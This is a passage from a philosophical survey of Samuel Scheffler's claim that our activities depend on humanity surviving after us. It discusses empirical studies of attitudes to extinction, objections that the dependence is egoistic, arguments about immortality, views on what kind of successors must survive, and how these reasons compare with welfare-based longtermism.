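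Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber addressed the question more directly in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a set of experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Most people ranked extinction worst. Participants were also asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or the one between 80 per cent and everybody. Fewer than a quarter chose the second. When the catastrophes sterilized people instead of killing them, the share rose to nearly half. It reached about three quarters when participants read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and far better future.

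The sterilization result supports Scheffler's move from the asteroid to infertility, because participants gave more weight to humanity's future when nobody was killed. Even then, about half did not think the loss of all future generations was the greater step. This is some evidence against the view that humanity's future obviously takes priority, though sterilizing 80 per cent of humanity is a huge harm to weigh against it. Participants were also making moral judgments about disasters. They were not asked to weigh humanity's survival against their own, or whether they would still see any point in their work, so the experiments did not test the narrow comparative claim.

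### Is the dependence selfish?

Scheffler says that our dependence on future people shows limits to our egoism. According to Johnston, Frankfurt and Wolf reply that it is evidence of egoism, because if humanity's end would wreck my own engagement with life, I have a self-regarding reason to hope that it doesn't come. Johnston adds that, on this reasoning, I need humanity to outlast me by only a few generations, and horrible global warming after that would be no concern of mine.

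Kolodny is more willing than Scheffler to say that we are motivated to put humanity's survival before our own. He means that, given the opportunity, we would sincerely see stronger reasons to choose humanity's survival, without needing any special argument. But he too suggests that this concern may ultimately be egoistic.

Scheffler replies that the word "egoism" matters little. He wants to point out how vulnerable we are to the fate of people we will never meet, and that vulnerability is real whether or not we call it selfish. This is fair, but it concedes a lot, since someone can be vulnerable to the fate of the electricity grid without caring about the grid for its own sake.

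Scheffler could have given a better reply using the drug he imagines for the last generation, which would make them falsely believe that humanity will survive. Anyone who thinks the drug a poor substitute for a real future must want more than to have their own enthusiasm back. Hiller is less sure what such preferences show. He borrows Joel Feinberg's story about Abraham Lincoln, who stopped his coach to rescue some struggling pigs and then said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg answered that the pigs would not have troubled Lincoln unless he already cared about them. Hiller asks us to suppose that Lincoln would happily have taken a pill to stop caring, in which case his concern would be genuine but shallow. But this pill would remove the concern rather than create a false belief, so someone might refuse Scheffler's drug and still be glad to take the pill.

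Frankfurt also suspects that our wish for the species to continue signifies little more than that "natural selection has ensured that we have those desires". Scheffler addresses a similar idea in his first lecture, where he says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love would not show that it isn't really love. Likewise, explaining where our concern for humanity came from does not settle whether it is selfish, or whether we would endorse it on reflection. Selection also explains attachment to one's own descendants more easily than it explains dismay at the loss of everybody's.

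Altshuler develops the egoistic reading. People want to leave traces of themselves, such as children, books or reputations, and traces need someone to notice them. He draws on Derek Parfit's view that survival is a matter of degree. After I die, some later thoughts will still be connected to mine through memories of me or advice I gave. The collective afterlife may then matter to us as a modest form of personal survival. This fits novelists and philosophers rather well, but is less suited to a cancer researcher who expects to be forgotten and wants the disease cured anyway, although Altshuler allows that people can have other reasons to care. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, defends Scheffler's conclusion on quite different grounds, appealing to our attachment to humanity rather than to what we contribute to its future well-being. If he is right, our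 distress at humanity's end is more like grief for someone we love than disappointment at a failed project.

### Why we might need to die

In the book's third lecture, *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler denies that endless survival would be good for us at all, although in the argument so far our own survival has counted as a good that we have learned to do without. He argues that personal immortality would undermine our confidence in our values, but that it is still reasonable to fear death.

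Scheffler starts from an essay by Bernard Williams. Some desires depend on my being alive: I want my tooth filled if I go on living, but I don't want to go on living in order to have it filled. Other desires, such as wanting to finish a novel or see my children grow up, give me a reason to stay alive, and Williams calls these categorical. According to an extract in Oxford University Press's *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*, death is an evil because it defeats categorical desires, but in an endless life those desires would eventually run out, and we would be left with nothing but ourselves, which would be boring.

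Scheffler sympathizes with this but relies more on the scarcity of time. He told Richard Marshall in an interview that we have to consider what is worth doing because we have so little time. He also thinks the value we find in life depends on its having stages and on the risk of loss and injury.

Kolodny asks how we can both fear death and need it. Scheffler holds that we fear death partly because it deprives us of good things to come, and partly because it extinguishes us. The first reason makes sense when death comes too soon. But if living forever would leave us with lives we could not value, it is hard to see what self-interested reason we have to avoid being extinguished as such.

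In his reply, Scheffler stresses that we see our lives as mortal whenever we work out what is worth caring about, and he struggles to find any value in living for ever. He told Marshall that people who wish for immortality usually want some version of their present lives to continue without end. He thinks that wish is confused, because those lives would not stay the same without death, but understandable as an expression of our love of life. So a person can dread the end of a life she loves without having any better alternative in mind. That seems right about dread, but it is harder to accept when she merely wants to live a little longer, a wish Kolodny thinks she can keep having indefinitely. If the wish is reasonable every year, she never reaches a year in which she ought to be content to die.

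Defenders of immortality can also deny that endless life would undermine our values. Kolodny points out that a life could have infinitely many stages, and that immortals could still suffer injury and loss, perhaps with longer to regret them. Opportunities could also be scarce even if time were not, since an immortal who misses a unique opportunity has missed it for good. Luca Ferrero, whom Altshuler cites, likewise argues that at least some of our projects need scarce opportunities rather than scarce time. Scheffler could reply that these would not be *our* values, and Kolodny accepts that immortals might not have human ones. But Scheffler also told Marshall that we have little or no idea what would matter to immortal beings, and if so, we can't say that nothing would.

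The third lecture would also supply the value missing from Hiller's table. If Scheffler is right about immortality, lives as long as humanity's might well be worth little to us, and we would value the human future much more. Hiller sets the lecture aside because an indefinitely long life is not an immortal one, but a life lasting many thousands of years would relieve the shortage of time nearly as well. However, this defence also weakens Scheffler's case, because if endless life is not worth having, our calm about not getting it is no evidence that we care more about strangers than about ourselves.

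## What has to survive, and does that give reasons beyond welfare to protect it?

So far, we have described the people on whom Scheffler thinks we depend only as humans who live after us. It matters what else has to be true of them. If we only need the people we love to outlive us, humanity could end with our grandchildren and we would have little reason to complain. If any thinking creatures could take the place of these future people, humanity wouldn't need to survive at all.

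### Loved ones, groups and strangers

Scheffler thinks it would be too hasty to conclude that we care only about the survival of the particular friends, families and traditions that give us a personal tie to the future. A cancer researcher could lose heart without any special loyalty to the patients she hoped to cure, and universal infertility would appal us even though it would kill none of our loved ones.

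But infertility would still end every nation, religion and craft, and Scheffler grants that part of our distress would be about those. So we can't learn from the infertile world whether we care about humanity over and above our groups. A case he mentions only in a note would be a better test. In 2009 the columnist David Brooks, following a suggestion by Tyler Cowen, imagined that a solar event had sterilized half the world's population. Suppose the sterilized half includes you and everyone who shares your language, religion and nationality. You were relying on your groups if you would lose heart as completely as people do in P. D. James's novel, and on humanity if births on the other side of the world would keep you going. The answer probably varies with the project. The cancer researcher would still have patients to cure, but a poet who writes in Welsh would have few future readers.

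### A new species of persons

In the long note that closes his first lecture, Scheffler asks whether we need human beings. He imagines that humans are about to die out and that a species of non-human persons will suddenly appear on earth. If this restored our confidence in what we do, perhaps we care about persons, and if not, perhaps we care about human beings in particular. Or we may care about whoever shares our values and carries on our traditions. In that case non-human persons with our values might do just as well, and human beings who lacked those values would be no help.

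Scheffler thinks we generally want our successors to hold the values we care about most, but that we also want human beings to survive, even though we know their values will change, sometimes in ways we would not welcome. A new species that replaced us "might provide some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history was related to ours. He doubts it would seem as good to us as the survival of our own species, partly because he doubts it would give us a personalized relation to the future. He adds that these are empirical questions and extremely difficult to answer.

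Scheffler's reason for preferring humans is weaker than it looks, because humans a thousand years from now may not belong to any of our groups or traditions either. If the new species learned our languages and joined our orchestras, we might feel more at home in its world than in our remote descendants' world. In a commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the writer takes Scheffler to require "beings like us, living lives like ours". "Like us" could refer to our biology or to our values, and Scheffler wants both to some degree. He needs more than the personal tie to explain why biology should count, and in his later work he appeals to love of humanity.

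### Shiffrin on preserving valuing

In her commentary, *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?*, Seana Shiffrin broadly accepts the afterlife conjecture, but she doubts that the loss of particular valued things explains why extinction would be so dispiriting. She suggests that we would mourn the whole human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing".

Shiffrin argues that some valuable things need to end. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, reports her examples of conversations and musical performances, which would lose value, or stop being what they were, if they went on for ever. Values also change. Old people may be sorry to see their grandchildren give up a custom, but they needn't despair if the grandchildren have found something else worth caring about. Shiffrin thinks people would despair in the doomsday scenario because valuable things would be lost "for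 no reason or for bad reasons".

We can test Shiffrin's explanation by imagining that humanity ends for a good reason. Suppose everyone alive agreed, after long thought, to have no children, because they had strong evidence that later generations would suffer terribly. If Shiffrin is right, this should be easier to bear than the asteroid, and it probably would be. But the cancer researcher's work would be no more useful than in the asteroid case. So Shiffrin explains why extinction would seem senseless better than she explains why so many activities would lose their point.

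She would also find the death of every human being less troubling than doomsday if another rational species followed us and "appreciated what we valued and why". Scheffler writes in a note that he too expects some consolation from such a species. They differ over how much would be missing, as Scheffler thinks we would still want the survivors to be human.

Shiffrin then points out that it doesn't trouble us that nobody valued anything before humans evolved, yet we dread a future in which nobody does. She imagines that we discover aliens created us very recently and left false evidence of a long human past. This would be unsettling, but not nearly as bad as discovering that we have no future. Scheffler suggests that we understand a human life as one link in a chain of generations, and Shiffrin's case indicates that we care much more about later generations than earlier ones. But someone whose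 life centres on an ancient religion might be devastated to learn that aliens had forged it.

### Recognition and attachment

Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby also denies that our successors must be human. She argues that they must recognize our existence, reasons, values and contributions, and value things similar to those we value. She thinks Scheffler misplaces the importance of the collective afterlife by tying it to what is valuable, and that it matters more because it helps us come to terms with death and see our lives as meaningful. Recognition seems a sensible requirement for that purpose, since a dying person may take comfort in the thought that others will know what she was trying to do. But cancer research would not need such recognition to be valuable, because a drug helps patients who have never heard of its inventor.

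Having human successors may not be enough either. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick imagines successive human generations that don't know earlier ones existed, so each has to start from scratch. The species survives, he writes, "but a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". *‘Humanity’* remarks that humanity, in this usage, seems almost like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up. By Blumenthal-Barby's test, these generations would not serve as an afterlife for us, because they would not know that we had lived. Shiffrin has less cause to object, since each generation would go on valuing things and acting on reasons. But most people would probably share Frick's sense that something important had been lost.

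Metz focuses more on how we are related to our successors than on what they are like. He takes Scheffler's main idea to be that our lives get meaning from contributing to humanity's later well-being. Many commentators have replied that doing good to ourselves and the people we already love would be enough. Metz instead thinks much of that meaning comes from attachment to humanity, which covers people whom the cancer example leaves out. A retired bus driver, for example, may have nothing to pass on to the twenty-third century and still be heartbroken that nobody will be alive then. Attachment doesn't explain as well why he would give up chess, since people who grieve for a friend often return to their hobbies in time.

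### Reasons that do not come from welfare

If we are attached to humanity, we may have reasons to protect it that don't depend on how much happiness the future would contain. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen points out that billions of people will die, many of them horribly and early, even if humanity does not go extinct. The difference seems to be that, without extinction, others will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because of how many flourishing lives the future could hold, and others because humanity is something valuable that already exists and deserves conserving. Mogensen lists Scheffler separately from both groups.

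Towards the end of his second lecture, Scheffler observes that people usually describe our reasons to care about future generations as obligations or responsibilities. That description emphasizes our power over them, whereas he wants to emphasize our dependence on them. If they matter so much to us, chances to protect them are "welcome opportunities" rather than burdens. We cannot survive our own deaths, but we can do something about climate change and nuclear proliferation.

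Scheffler (2018), in *Why worry about future generations?*, gives four kinds of reason to care about them. We love humanity and want it to continue. We have an interest in its survival, because the value of much that we do depends on it. We value particular things, such as music and science, and therefore want people to sustain them. And we have a kind of reciprocity with future people, who depend on us for their existence and circumstances while we depend on them for the point of many of our activities. None of these is a reason of beneficence, meaning a reason to benefit people simply because they are people. According to Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, Scheffler thinks it essential to focus on future generations rather than future persons or sentient beings. That makes sense if the reasons come from attachment, because a future generation continues a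 chain to which we belong, while a future person might have no connection to it.

By contrast, applying a duty to bring about as much welfare as possible requires a population axiology, a theory that ranks whole histories of the world by how good they are, even when they contain different numbers of people. The simplest theory adds up everyone's welfare. Ten billion people with a welfare of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with a welfare of 1 each have a total of a trillion, so the theory ranks the second world higher, even though life in it is barely worth living. Philosophers have looked for a better theory for decades without agreeing on one. In the Oxford lectures on which his book is based, Scheffler called it a mistake to think that our reasons to care about future generations depend on finding one. Even if everyone agreed on a theory, he asked, why should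 anyone care which outcome it ranked higher? Someone who loves humanity need not prefer the world of a trillion people, just as someone who loves her family need not want it to be as large as possible.

Scheffler borrows part of his view from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Suppose we have something worth 5 units of value. We could add another thing worth 5, or we could destroy what we have and make something worth 10. Someone who cares only about the total will be indifferent, since it is 10 either way. Cohen thinks any sane person has some bias towards keeping what already exists. Similarly, if Scheffler's new species were happier than we are and just as numerous, someone who wanted only the highest total should welcome replacing us with it, but someone attached to humanity would have a reason to refuse.

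Cohen appeals to the value of existing things, whereas Scheffler appeals to our valuing them. A person who values a rug that has been in her family for generations has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for equally fine rugs. Scheffler thinks such attachment requires acquaintance, so we cannot value children we haven't yet conceived, or novels that nobody has written, in the way we value existing ones. He accepts the apparent implication that we can't be attached to future generations either, but says his view is "only superficially paradoxical" because we are attached to humanity and its practices as they are now, and they can't go on without new people.

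Nebel objects that this makes our reasons to preserve things depend too much on what we happen to value. He does not value opera or Slavic literature, but he would still have some reason to save them from destruction. A misanthrope also seems to have some reason to prevent human extinction, and the attachments Scheffler appeals to don't supply it. Nebel also doubts the acquaintance requirement, since we have reason to protect wilderness that no human has ever touched. He suggests that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we should preserve it when continuing to exist would be good *for it*. That is plausible for a person or a friendship, but it is hard to say what would be good for humanity as opposed to the people in it. Scheffler can explain the misanthrope's reason more easily by appealing to beneficence, since he offers his own reasons as additions to it.

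*One Life to Lead* (Scheffler 2025), the most recent statement of his position, is a broader defence of leading our lives through our attachments instead of trying to transcend them. Reviewing it in the London Review of Books in February 2026, Thomas Nagel reports that, for Scheffler, special concern for the people close to us is part of valuing those relationships, not a bias, and that morality includes the claims of our attachments, within limits set by fairness and equal treatment. Nagel would have liked more on what sort of impartiality is compatible with such attachments. This gap matters a good deal for future generations, because if my attachments justify doing more for my family than for strangers, they may also justify doing much more for people alive today than for people in three hundred years.

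### Greaves's objection

In a 2019 review in *Ethics*, Hilary Greaves found the 2018 book rich and thought-provoking, but argued that Scheffler's position is closer to utilitarianism than he supposes.

Greaves considers what Scheffler's reasons could be. They might be self-interested, which would at least make them independent of morality. But the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake, and she thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to protect them largely so that she can feel better about her own life as she cycles to work or hangs out the laundry. Scheffler rejects this reading. He says we have an interest in future generations partly because they matter to us, and they don't matter to us *solely* because of that interest. Greaves answers that the interest then adds nothing to the love and valuing on which it rests. Scheffler might instead only be observing that we love humanity,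 but that describes us without giving us a reason. Or he might be giving moral reasons. In that case, she thinks they are the same kind as the utilitarian's: future generations matter, and they also matter to us because we are fairly decent creatures who recognize this.

Greaves adds that utilitarians need not talk about duty, and that many of them have little interest in it. Their basic claim is that the world's history will go enormously better if future generations exist and flourish, and that we have some reason to promote what is better. This is a fair correction, and it weakens Scheffler's contrast between burdens and opportunities.

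Greaves's list of possibilities seems to leave out the kind of reason a mother has to sit up with her sick child. The mother isn't acting from self-interest, and her love is more than a fact about her psychology. Her reason also isn't simply that the world goes better when somebody looks after the child, since that would give a neighbour an equal reason. Scheffler's account of valuing is meant to make room for reasons like hers. Greaves would have to show that there are no such reasons, or that they cannot extend to humanity. The second may be easier to show, because nobody knows humanity the way a mother knows her child.

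The dispute makes a practical difference when we have to choose between futures that all contain people. Utilitarians who add up welfare have a reason to want more happy people and to accept a happier species replacing us, while the attachments Scheffler describes give no such reason. Both sides agree that we should prevent extinction, and a reader who cares only about that may well feel, as Greaves does, that the two views differ little.

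### Frick's alternative

Frick also looks for a reason to sustain humanity that does not depend on maximizing the number of happy lives. Many people think that creating an extra happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, a view philosophers call the intuition of neutrality. John Broome objects that this neutrality is greedy, because it can cancel out harms. A change that adds people and also harms some existing ones may count as neutral overall. Frick discusses this debate, but he contrasts the appeal to additional lives with an appeal to humanity's final value, meaning the value it has for its own sake. Sustaining humanity is then the appropriate response to that value.

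This gives the misanthrope a reason too, because humanity's value does not depend on anyone's attachment to it. But Frick has to show that humanity has this value and that the right response is to keep humanity going. Nebel points out that sandcastles and chalk drawings can be valuable without our having any reason to preserve them forever. Unlike a song, humanity doesn't seem to have a natural end, so these examples don't refute Frick's view.

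James Lenman, whom Scheffler cites, argued in 2002 that since human beings will die out one day, it makes no difference from an impersonal perspective whether this happens sooner or later. Lenman nevertheless allows that we have good "generation-centred reasons" to prefer that it happen later. Scheffler's reasons could survive this argument, because they belong to people in particular generations who care about what comes next. Frick's could survive it only if humanity's value gives us a reason to prefer a longer history even from an impersonal perspective.

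### How far ahead the reasons reach

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority. To illustrate the numbers behind it, Greaves writes that, in welfare terms, raising the chance of imminent extinction by 0.00001 per cent is roughly as bad as an event that wipes out 10 per cent of the population throughout the next century. Ten per cent of the present population is a little under a billion people, and 0.00001 per cent is one ten-millionth, so the two losses are about equal if the future could hold some ten quadrillion lives.

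Hiller, who rejects Scheffler's argument, says that if it were sound it would support "at least a limited form of ethical longtermism" and give us a strong motive to deal with climate change. The support would be limited because our dependence on future people has a limit. Scheffler replied to the Alvy Singer case that we need a long future, but not an endless one. Suppose the point of my work is secure as long as humanity has ten thousand years left. Another million years would then do nothing more to secure it, though they would multiply the welfare at stake by about a hundred if the population stayed the same size.

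Love of humanity has no such limit. Scheffler says we want the chain of generations to extend into the indefinite future, with each generation able to flourish, and a person who loves humanity would hardly be content for it to end as soon as her own projects were safe. But the strength of this love does not grow in proportion to the number of people either. It gives no reason to prefer ten quadrillion lives to one quadrillion over the same period, so it can't yield the equivalence that Greaves describes.

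Scheffler also doesn't say how much weight to give a small change in the risk of extinction compared with the deaths of people now alive. Longtermists can fairly complain that this is what a government with a limited budget most needs to know. He could answer that people who love both their children and their country have no fixed way to weigh one against the other either, and still manage to decide. They can do this for most decisions they face, but few of them ever have to weigh a billion lives against a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction.
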